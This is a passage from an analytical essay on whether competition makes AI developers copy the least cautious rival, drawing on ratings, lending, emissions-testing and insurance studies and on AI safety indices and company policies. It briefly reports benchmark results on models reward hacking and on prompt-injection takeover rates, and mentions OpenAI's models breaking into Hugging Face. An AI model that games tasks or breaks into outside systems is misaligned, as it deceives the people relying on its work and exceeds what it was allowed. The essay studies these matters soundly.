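In these simulations, every firm competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead gave each firm its own set of rivals and let it copy only those rivals. Giving every firm the same small number of rivals changed almost nothing. But when a few firms had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became much less common in short races.

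The researchers then made some firms permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, converting a few firms shifted many others towards safety. In very long races, one permanently safe firm among a thousand was often enough to make every firm safe, so the most influential firm in such a population can matter more than the least cautious one.

This result depends on how the simulation measures success. It adds up a firm's earnings from all its races, so a well-connected firm looks successful partly because it competes more often, and other firms copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided earnings by the number of connections, the benefit largely disappeared. The permanently safe firms also stay in business no matter how often they lose, which a real company could do only if its investors kept funding it.

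## Evidence from lending, credit ratings, insurance, vehicle testing and science

Players in the race experiment often copied a rival's last unsafe choice, but they were playing for only a few pounds. Firms in several older industries have faced a similar choice with their business at stake, and their records show how strict each firm was.

Many studies of these industries find that firms become laxer on average when they have more competitors. That alone doesn't show that the least cautious firm sets the standard. Suppose three vehicle inspectors fail 10%, 8% and 2% of cars, an average of 6.7%, and competition then brings the average down to 5%. This could happen in at least three ways:

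- Every inspector becomes a quarter more lenient, perhaps because each has less profit to protect.
- The strictest inspector loses its customers and closes.
- The two strict inspectors both drop to 6.5% to keep up with the lax one, which stays at 2%.

The lax inspector makes the others less strict only in the last case. To support this part of the claim, a study has to show that strict firms lower their standards towards those of a laxer rival, and that they lower them further when the rival is laxer.

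### Rating agencies and a more lenient competitor

The most direct test comes from credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Banks pooled loans and bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices, with the safest slice first in line for payment. They paid agencies such as Moody's and S&P to rate the slices, and wanted as much of each CDO as possible rated AAA, the top grade.

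In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied 716 collateralized debt obligations that both Moody's and S&P had rated. Each agency had published rules for estimating how likely the underlying assets were to default, individually and together. Because the agencies set these rules before seeing any particular deal, the rules show how strict each agency would have been without pressure from the other.

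The agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults were linked differed by 57%. On about 44% of the deals, these differences were enough to change the size of the AAA slice by more than five percentage points.

Yet their final ratings rarely differed. In a larger sample of slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% by dollar value. The agencies reached the same ratings by adjusting their own models' results. For example, if S&P's model allowed 70% of a CDO to be AAA and S&P approved 80%, its adjustment was ten percentage points.

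Griffin and colleagues compared these adjustments with the gap between the two models. S&P adjusted upwards by about seven points for every ten by which Moody's model was more generous. Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5 points for every ten by which S&P's model was more generous. These figures control for the CDO's type, year and risk. On these estimates, each agency moved part of the way towards a more lenient competitor.

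The agencies didn't discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was planning. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis about the one particularly questionable deal he had been able to refuse. The banker then brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

### Whether the agencies had good reasons to adjust

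An agency might depart from its model to account for something the model leaves out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager. If such adjustments tended to bring S&P closer to Moody's view, S&P would seem to be giving in even if it were only trying to be thorough.

Griffin and colleagues checked this against later downgrades. Adjustments based on useful knowledge should have produced ratings that lasted, but an adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a downgrade by 93% at S&P and by 32–42% at Moody's. Where S&P had originally seen more risk than Moody's, it tended to cut its rating further during the crisis. Once the deals had been sold, both agencies seem to have returned to their original views.

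The way banks designed the deals is harder to rule out as an explanation. The bank proposed the size of each slice, and banks seem to have worked from Moody's model more often than from S&P's. If a bank fitted a CDO to Moody's model and S&P accepted the proposal, S&P's adjustment would automatically equal the gap between the two models. This could explain why S&P also approved less AAA than its own model allowed when Moody's was stricter, since the bank hadn't asked for more. But it doesn't excuse S&P when its own model was stricter, because accepting the bank's proposal then meant giving AAA to debt that didn't qualify under S&P's model.

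The sample may also exaggerate how readily agencies gave in. It contains only deals that both agencies rated, so it omits any deal an agency lost by refusing to adjust.

Investors were poorly placed to punish the agencies. The odds of a serious failure to meet the deal's terms were about a third as high for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies as for those rated by both, though only 11% of CDOs had a single rating and they may have differed in other ways. Yet investors accepted a return about 0.05 percentage points lower on CDOs that both agencies had rated, apparently because they thought two ratings were safer than one. The agencies' adjustments had no detectable effect on the returns investors demanded.

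The pattern may not have continued after the boom. Owlett (2016) repeated part of the analysis in a student thesis, using CDOs issued after the crisis, and found that those with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one.

### Mortgage lenders after new rivals arrive

In the American mortgage boom, a lender could win business by approving people it would once have turned down. Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, studied more than 50 million applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They measured strictness mainly by the share of applications denied, and separated subprime lenders, which specialised in riskier borrowers, from prime lenders.

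When new lenders gained a larger share of an area's applications, subprime lenders already working there denied fewer applicants. Established prime lenders also denied fewer, but the change was much smaller. In a related estimate, when the number of lenders in an area rose by one standard deviation, subprime denial rates fell by about 3 percentage points, while prime denial rates did not change significantly.

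Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that new entrants forced local lenders to lower their standards. The entrants paid 2.7% on their liabilities, compared with 2.9% for established lenders, and this cheaper borrowing allowed them to put pressure on those lenders.

However, new lenders don't choose areas at random. They may have entered places where they expected borrowers to do well, and established lenders may have relaxed their standards there for the same reason. The analysis allows for local incomes, unemployment and house prices, and a separate check allows for changes in who was applying, but the data contained no credit scores. In the version published in 2012, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues emphasise growing demand for credit as a cause of the crisis, and a boom in demand can lower standards even if no lender copies another.

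The comparison also uses the entrants' market share rather than their leniency. A careful entrant with cheap funding would have put similar pressure on established lenders. The result therefore shows that firms respond to new competition, but not that they follow the most lenient competitor.

When Dell'Ariccia and colleagues combined prime and subprime lenders, they found the opposite result, with established lenders denying more applications as entrants gained ground. Their explanation is that rejected borrowers can apply to another lender, so when there are more lenders, each one sees more applicants whom others have already rejected. A lender that expects this has a reason to become stricter.

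A change in the mix of lenders could produce the same result, because subprime lenders denied applicants about two and a half times as often as prime lenders. For example, if prime lenders deny 14% of applicants, subprime lenders deny 35%, and subprime lenders receive a quarter of all applications, the overall denial rate is 19.3%. If both groups' denial rates then fall by one percentage point but the subprime share of applications rises to 35%, the overall rate rises to 20.4%. The separate results for prime and subprime lenders are therefore a better guide to how individual firms behaved.

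### Vehicle inspectors with more neighbours

In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions at a price fixed by the government, so they can't attract customers by charging less. They can still attract them by illegally passing cars that should fail. This can be profitable because a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and repairs and servicing are worth far more to a garage than the test.

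Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates for similar cars at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means more than one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed now passed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

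Stations with more neighbours might have higher pass rates for reasons other than lenient testing, so the researchers looked at where the effect was strongest. The table shows the change in the pass rate for each additional nearby rival, in percentage points.

| Group | Change per additional rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |
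| Other cars | +0.11 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | no increase |

The effect appears only in cars built before 2001, whose faults were easier to hide under the rules. It is also absent at stations that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities. Owners of luxury cars switch stations less often, and competition didn't help their cars pass. One would expect these patterns if stations were cheating to keep customers. But nobody assigned rivals to stations at random, and Bennett and colleagues say they can't establish cause definitively. For instance, neighbouring mechanics might teach one another how to cheat.

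New stations respond to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates suggest that new stations were the stricter ones in most places. With no rival nearby, a new station passes about one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. Its pass rate is higher than an established station's only when both have five or more nearby rivals, according to a new calculation from the published figures. Only about 6% of stations had that many.

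The study comes closest to testing the claim when it compares the strictest and most lenient stations. Stations with a rival nearby were less likely than isolated ones to be among the strictest tenth in the state (9.1% compared with 10.9%). They were only slightly more likely to be among the most lenient tenth, and that difference could easily be due to chance. This pattern would appear if strict stations became more lenient to match lax ones, while lax stations didn't change. But it would also appear if strict stations lost their customers and closed, and a fifth of all stations stopped testing during the study. Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals but didn't test whether a station became laxer when a particular neighbour was laxer.

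Research on carmakers has the same limitation. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer. The study measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers, not by how much rival carmakers cheated.

Stricter rules may not solve the problem when firms can manipulate the test. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately afterwards.

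### Insurers with little to lose

Liability insurers collect premiums years before they pay claims, so an insurer can charge too little for a long time before anyone notices. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, examined whether some insurers had done this before the American liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, and whether they could have made other insurers lower their prices.

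They considered two kinds of insurer that might charge too little. One underestimates its future claims, as the unilateralist's curse predicts for the firm with the lowest price. The other knows its price is too low but has little to lose if claims are high.

Suppose an insurer collects $95 million in premiums for policies that are equally likely to cost $80 million or $120 million. A well-funded insurer would gain $15 million or lose $25 million, for an average loss of $5 million. If an insurer's owners have only $10 million at stake, they would gain $15 million or lose $10 million, for an average gain of $2.5 million, because the rest of the loss falls on the people the insurer can no longer pay. A careful competitor can match the price and expect to lose money, or charge more and lose customers.

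An insurer that has charged too little eventually has to raise its estimate of the claims it will pay. Harrington and Danzon compared these revisions, and the growth in premiums, across insurers. Their evidence fitted the explanation that some insurers charge too little because they have little to lose, but not the explanation that some do so because they have worse information than others.

In this market, poorly funded firms seem to have caused more underpricing than unusually optimistic ones, which suggests that poorly funded firms may also be the greater concern in AI. Optimism was still a problem, but it was widely shared. Harrington and Danzon also found that changes in the pattern of claims had caused large forecasting errors across the whole industry. If every firm makes the same mistake, prices can be too low everywhere without any one firm leading the rest.

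The main doubt is how far careful insurers followed with lower prices. Harrington and Danzon's theory explains how a firm with little to lose could push down its rivals' prices, but revised claims estimates are better evidence of which insurers charged too little than of which cut prices in response. Estimates can also rise because of bad luck, regardless of the insurer's motives.

### Racing to publish first

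Scientists compete to publish first because the first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this competition in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

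Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein structure was likely to be from what scientists knew before the work began. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and teams completed them faster and to a lower standard. Important proteins may also be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first. For these scientists, the link between a structure's promise and its quality was weaker, which suggests that the race was at least partly responsible for the lower standard.

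A team in this position hurries because it might come second, and it would do so even if every rival were meticulous. The study is therefore good evidence that racing lowers quality, but it provides little evidence on whether the least careful team determines how carefully the others work.

### Where competition raised standards or changed little

Competition has also made a credit rating agency more careful. Moody's and S&P have faced new competition in corporate bonds from two smaller agencies. Fitch, like its larger rivals, is paid by the companies whose bonds it rates, while Egan-Jones was paid by investors. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn showing that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings. They also cite Xia, who found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings, especially for companies that outsiders found hard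 to assess.

The likely reason is that the two entrants served different customers. A company that sells bonds wants a high rating, while an investor who buys them wants an accurate one. An agency that competes with Egan-Jones looks bad if Egan-Jones's ratings prove more reliable. This comparison rests on only two studies, and the entrants differed in other ways, but it suggests that a new competitor can raise or lower standards depending on who pays it.

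Competition also tends to improve quality that customers can easily see. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers kept more goods in stock when they had more competition. Shoppers notice an empty shelf immediately, so stock levels are more like a chatbot's everyday reliability than its hidden dangers.

Sometimes all firms lower their standards and the outcome barely changes. Bennett and colleagues describe research by Snyder on American liver-transplant centres, which competed to get their patients higher on the waiting list. Some centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to make them look sicker. Because competing centres did the same, patients ended up about where they would have been if every centre had been honest. As in Polborn's model, nobody gained an advantage by matching competitors, but here the matching mostly wasted hospital resources,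 whereas in the model it raised the chance of disaster.

### How far these cases resemble AI development

The table lists the main similarities and differences between each industry and the development of frontier AI.

| Industry | What AI development shares with it | What is different about AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Buyers can't easily see how careful the firm was, and failures may appear years later. | Most customers pay for capability, not for leniency itself. |
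| Mortgages | New competitors can put pressure on established firms before the losses appear. | A developer doesn't automatically lose money when it serves a dangerous user, as a lender does on a bad loan it keeps. |
| Vehicle tests | Much of the harm falls on outsiders, and firms may be able to pass a test without removing the danger. | There are only a few leading firms, and they can compete on price and performance. |
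| Liability insurance | A firm can take a risk now whose full cost it could never pay. | No long record of claims shows how often catastrophes happen. |
| Structural biology | Being first brings a large reward, so extra checking is costly. | Releasing a dangerous system can do harm that later work can't correct. |

The most important factor appears to be whether people can judge quality. In the rating and emissions studies, the people harmed couldn't tell strict firms from lax ones, so firms gained little by being strict. AI developers are in a similar position when users can't see the danger.

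AI firms are probably less prone to matching a less cautious competitor than rating agencies and vehicle testers were, because their customers want different things. A bank that wanted a larger AAA slice and a driver who wanted a pass were both asking for leniency. Someone who buys an AI model usually wants it to be useful, and may value some safeguards.

An AI company that gets users a rival has turned away has less reason than a lender to become stricter, because misuse would mostly harm third parties.

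New York also supervised its testing stations much more closely than any government supervises the safety of AI models. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The audits presumably reduced cheating, but stations with more rivals were nevertheless more lenient in the data for 2007–2010.

None of these industries has the shared threshold that makes matching so complete in Polborn's model. A rating agency that copied a lenient competitor issued a bad rating under its own name, and a garage that passed a dirty car added to the pollution, so both were closer to the independent-risk rule. S&P still moved about 70% of the way towards Moody's, so the prospect of losing customers can be enough to produce substantial matching.

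## What AI developers spend on safety and how far they differ

If strict AI developers follow a laxer rival, as S&P partly followed Moody's, their safety measures should weaken towards the level of the laxest firm, and the differences between firms should shrink. Shrinking differences alone wouldn't show this, because differences also shrink when careless firms improve.

Lasting differences would count against the claim that firms match each other's safety investment, but not against the claim that the riskiest firm causes most of the danger, which doesn't depend on matching. Large differences could also remain if firms matched each other only partly. Griffin and colleagues could compare each rating agency's decisions with its own published model, but there is no similar baseline for Anthropic or Google, because nobody knows how strict they would be without rivals.

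### Safety staff and money

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, surveyed nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Among other things, it asked how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies replied, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, gave a number. The table shows what the companies and the institute's reviewers reported.

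| Company | Safety staff | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several teams, including alignment, interpretability and safeguards; no headcount | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Two main groups with eight listed subteams and projects; no headcount | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | No headcount | Survey response |
| Meta | Teams for preparedness, alignment and security; no headcount | Meta |
| Z.ai | At least 10 technical staff | Z.ai |
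| Alibaba Cloud | A team for its Qwen models and a company security team; no headcount | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful safety team | Future of Life Institute |
| DeepSeek | No survey response | Future of Life Institute |

The one number, from Z.ai, is hard to use. The survey asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions, from longer-term research. Z.ai described its staff as working on product safety, so its figure could be far below ten if product safety were excluded.

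Published spending figures are no more comparable. OpenAI told the institute that its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. But an unstated share of the money will go to health, and neither figure measures what OpenAI gives up for safety when it develops its own models.

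Anthropic's accounts give a total for computing but don't list safety spending separately. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. That total covers everything from training new models to answering customers' questions.

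Published research is easier to observe. The institute's reviewers rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind higher than the others on preparing for extreme risks, mainly because the three had published more relevant research and supported more outside researchers. The reviewers found little sign that xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai were working on such risks. Publication is an imperfect measure of caution because a company can publish a method without using it, and its rivals can use the method without having paid for the research.

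### What became of OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new "superalignment" team. The team would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised 20%.

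The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and none of what it would add later. If a company with 100 units of computing power promises 20 of them to safety, and its total grows to 900 units within two years, it can keep that promise in full while its safety team's share falls from 20% to 2.2%.

OpenAI's failure to deliver fits the prediction that competition reduces investment in safety, since chips running safety experiments can't train products at the same time. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was copying a less cautious rival, because a company with no competitors might also have preferred to use its chips on products.

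### Why a safety budget is hard to read

Even full budgets wouldn't show how much each company gives up for safety, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to delete a customer's files and is also easier to sell. If two companies each have 40 engineers working on this, one might report 40 safety staff and the other none.

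Safety spending can also rise while its share of the budget falls, so a critic who reports a cut and a company that reports an increase can both be right. If Anthropic had spent 10% of its computing budget on safety in the first half of 2025 and 5% a year later, the share would have halved, but the amount would have grown from $233 million to $448 million. (The percentages are invented.)

Which figure matters depends on how quickly the danger grows. Under the assumptions used earlier with the formula from Jensen and colleagues, an increase from $233 million to $448 million would offset a 39% rise in performance, if a dollar bought the same amount of computing in both years. Any larger rise would leave the company less safe than before.

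Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI systems do more of the work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. A small safety team may now do what once took a large one, if safety researchers get similar help. But if most of the help goes to people improving capabilities, the imbalance between safety and capabilities work could grow even where the two have equal numbers of staff.

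A safety budget doesn't include delays like Anthropic's six-week one, or revenue that a company turns away. Mint also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. That is $1.7–2.3 billion of the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months. If Anthropic could identify and cut off all these customers, it would lose that revenue, but the loss wouldn't count as spending. Not all of the loss would be for safety, since the rule-breakers probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers.

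What a company discloses also depends on its audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wants to look like a normal company to investors. Companies answering a safety survey are tempted to do the opposite. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, so a shortage of money is unlikely to limit its safety work. Lost time and shortages of chips and researchers are more likely limits.

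### Whether the gap between firms has narrowed

Because comparable safety budgets are not available, the AI Safety Index is the best record of how developers differ over time. For the latest edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades in each area and then averaged the six results.

The table shows the overall grades in all four editions. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum, gives exact first-edition grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

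| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F | 0.65 |
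| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Each letter grade covers a range of scores. In Winter 2025, the best company's C+ meant a score below 2.7, where a B− starts, and the worst company's D− meant a score of at least 0.7. The gap between them was therefore less than 2.0 points. By Summer 2026, the gap among the same eight companies had widened to 2.19 points.

The average score for these eight companies fell slightly, from at least 1.41 to 1.39. The clearest drops were among the lowest-scoring firms, whereas the strict firms would have led the fall if they were matching the least cautious one. DeepSeek lost at least 0.53 points and xAI at least 0.35, while Anthropic can't have lost more than 0.04. Meta's score rose, and it now ranks fourth after coming last in 2024.

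Meta came last in the first edition, DeepSeek in the second, Alibaba Cloud in the third and Mistral in the fourth. These changes partly reflect which companies the institute chose to grade, but they make it harder to name a single firm that the others could be following.

The strict firms did weaken their commitments to pause. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped theirs, some of them citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode. A company's overall grade can therefore stay stable even as it retreats from the measure that would set it back most in a race.

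The gap between developers also depends on the kind of safety. In Summer 2026, grades for sharing information ran from B+ to D−, while grades for preparing for extreme risks, which the index calls existential safety, ran only from D+ to F. The Independent reported that no company scored above D on existential safety in Winter 2025, so every developer was already near the bottom, and the best grade has since risen slightly. One would expect such low grades if a race had kept them all from doing much, but also if nobody yet knew how to control a system more capable than people.

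### Objections to the grades

The index largely measures what companies disclose, which is the most serious objection to it. Future of Life Institute staff acknowledge that they often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that they have to assume official reports are true. xAI didn't return the survey in 2026, though it had done so for the previous editions that had one. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so some of xAI's drop may reflect its failure to respond. Its conduct mattered too, since reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

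Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators, and not every reviewer grades every area. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, which could reflect changes in the evidence or the panel as much as changes at the company. The latest edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

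The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer either. It wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One of the seven reviewers leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Such advocacy may make all the grades harsher, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the gap between companies grew.

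eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. OpenAI's second place, for instance, rests on evidence collected before its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Disclosure scores and tests of models

Researchers at Stanford and three other universities measure AI developers' disclosure separately in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in between.

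The drop may not reflect a general decline, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. New companies can lower an average even if no existing company's score changes. If ten companies still average 58 and four newcomers each score 14, the overall average falls to about 45.

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what developers disclose. The AI safety company Gray Swan runs a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without really doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results on this benchmark ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two Claude models at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

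Another benchmark measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google had the two best models, and attacks on the better one, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download, did worst, at 94.3%. Google ranked near the bottom on one test and at the top on the other partly because the low result was for Flash, its faster, cheaper line, and the high one was for Argon, its flagship.

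Differences this large suggest that developers haven't all settled at the level of the laxest one, at least for faults that annoy customers. A company gains little by copying a rival whose model cheats at half its tasks. The results depend on skill as well as caution, since xAI may have tried to stop the cheating and failed. The tracker's makers have ties to the industry. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Gray Swan developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says it pays for its public evaluations itself.

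### When each developer published a safety framework

More AI companies adopted safety frameworks, though slowly. If the least cautious firm set the standard, companies with frameworks would have abandoned them to keep up with companies without them.

| Company | First published framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
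| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (full version) | 17, 23 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | More than 32 |

Adler cites the 17-month gap between Anthropic's framework and Meta's as a reason not to rely on a race to the top. The dates also suggest that much of the pressure to publish came from governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework in the month of the first summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the second. More recently, according to the Future of Life Institute, the five companies with frameworks expanded them as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

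Having a framework doesn't make a company cautious. The reviewers judged xAI's risk thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Frameworks also differ in how much they require, and a less demanding one is easier to implement fully, so companies' claims of compliance are hard to compare. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said its implementation was still in progress. Yet reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework below those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

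### Testing time and missing documents

Polborn's model gives the most reason to expect companies to match their rivals on testing, because a company that tests for less time saves money and gains on its rivals. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Testers got six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

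There are few later figures. In the 2026 survey, two companies each reported that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to a model before release was more than two weeks and at most three. These are maximums for a single tester, so they don't show whether testing times have recovered since 2025. Time alone also doesn't measure effort, because automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, though they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to look for.

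The timing of testing also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its own teams were already using the model before outside testers finished. Testing that finishes before public release but after internal use begins does not prevent harm inside the company in the meantime.

Developers normally release a new model with a system card or model card, a report that describes the model's risks and how they tested it. Several important releases in 2025 came without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

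A document can also omit the last changes to a model. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card didn't mention them. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version they tested.

Three companies, with grades as different as OpenAI's and xAI's, omitted the documents within about four months. Matching would produce this convergence, but the companies could also have skipped the documents independently as they hurried to release products. Separating these explanations requires more than dates and grades. It requires evidence of what a company knew about its rivals when it decided, and whether it would have decided differently without those rivals.

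## How AI developers respond when a rival loosens or tightens

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for what they would do if a rival took more or fewer precautions. In 2026, both companies stopped some of their work on safety grounds while competitors kept releasing models, which provides a rough test of whether they follow their rivals in practice.

### Which rivals the policies refer to

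OpenAI's policy comes closest to letting the least cautious firm set the standard. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." One such release would be enough to permit this, even if all the other developers remained careful. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line.

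The requirements OpenAI might adjust are central to its policy. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with "High" capabilities. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its requirements. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

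The last condition lets OpenAI move towards a careless rival but not all the way. Whether OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk depends on how the firms' risks combine. Suppose the rival carries a 10% risk of disaster, and relaxing its requirements would raise OpenAI's own risk from 2% to 5%. Under the weakest-link rule, the overall risk stays at 10%, so OpenAI may relax them. If the risks are independent, the overall risk rises from 11.8% to 14.5%, so OpenAI should keep them.

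The rule was probably still in force in early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way by August, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it. In its August and September statements about its Astra model, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, not an adjustment to match a rival.

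Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Version 3.4, has three rules about competitors in an appendix that was added in Version 3.0. The table summarises the rules. The first two apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whose conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead | The nearest follower |
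| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at this level can make such an argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay if necessary | The least careful of these competitors |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Any more careful competitor |

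Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads resembles the leader's choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic would use its lead for safety work, and how much it did would depend only on how far behind the follower was, not on how careful it was. The promise may rarely apply, because American developers are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart.

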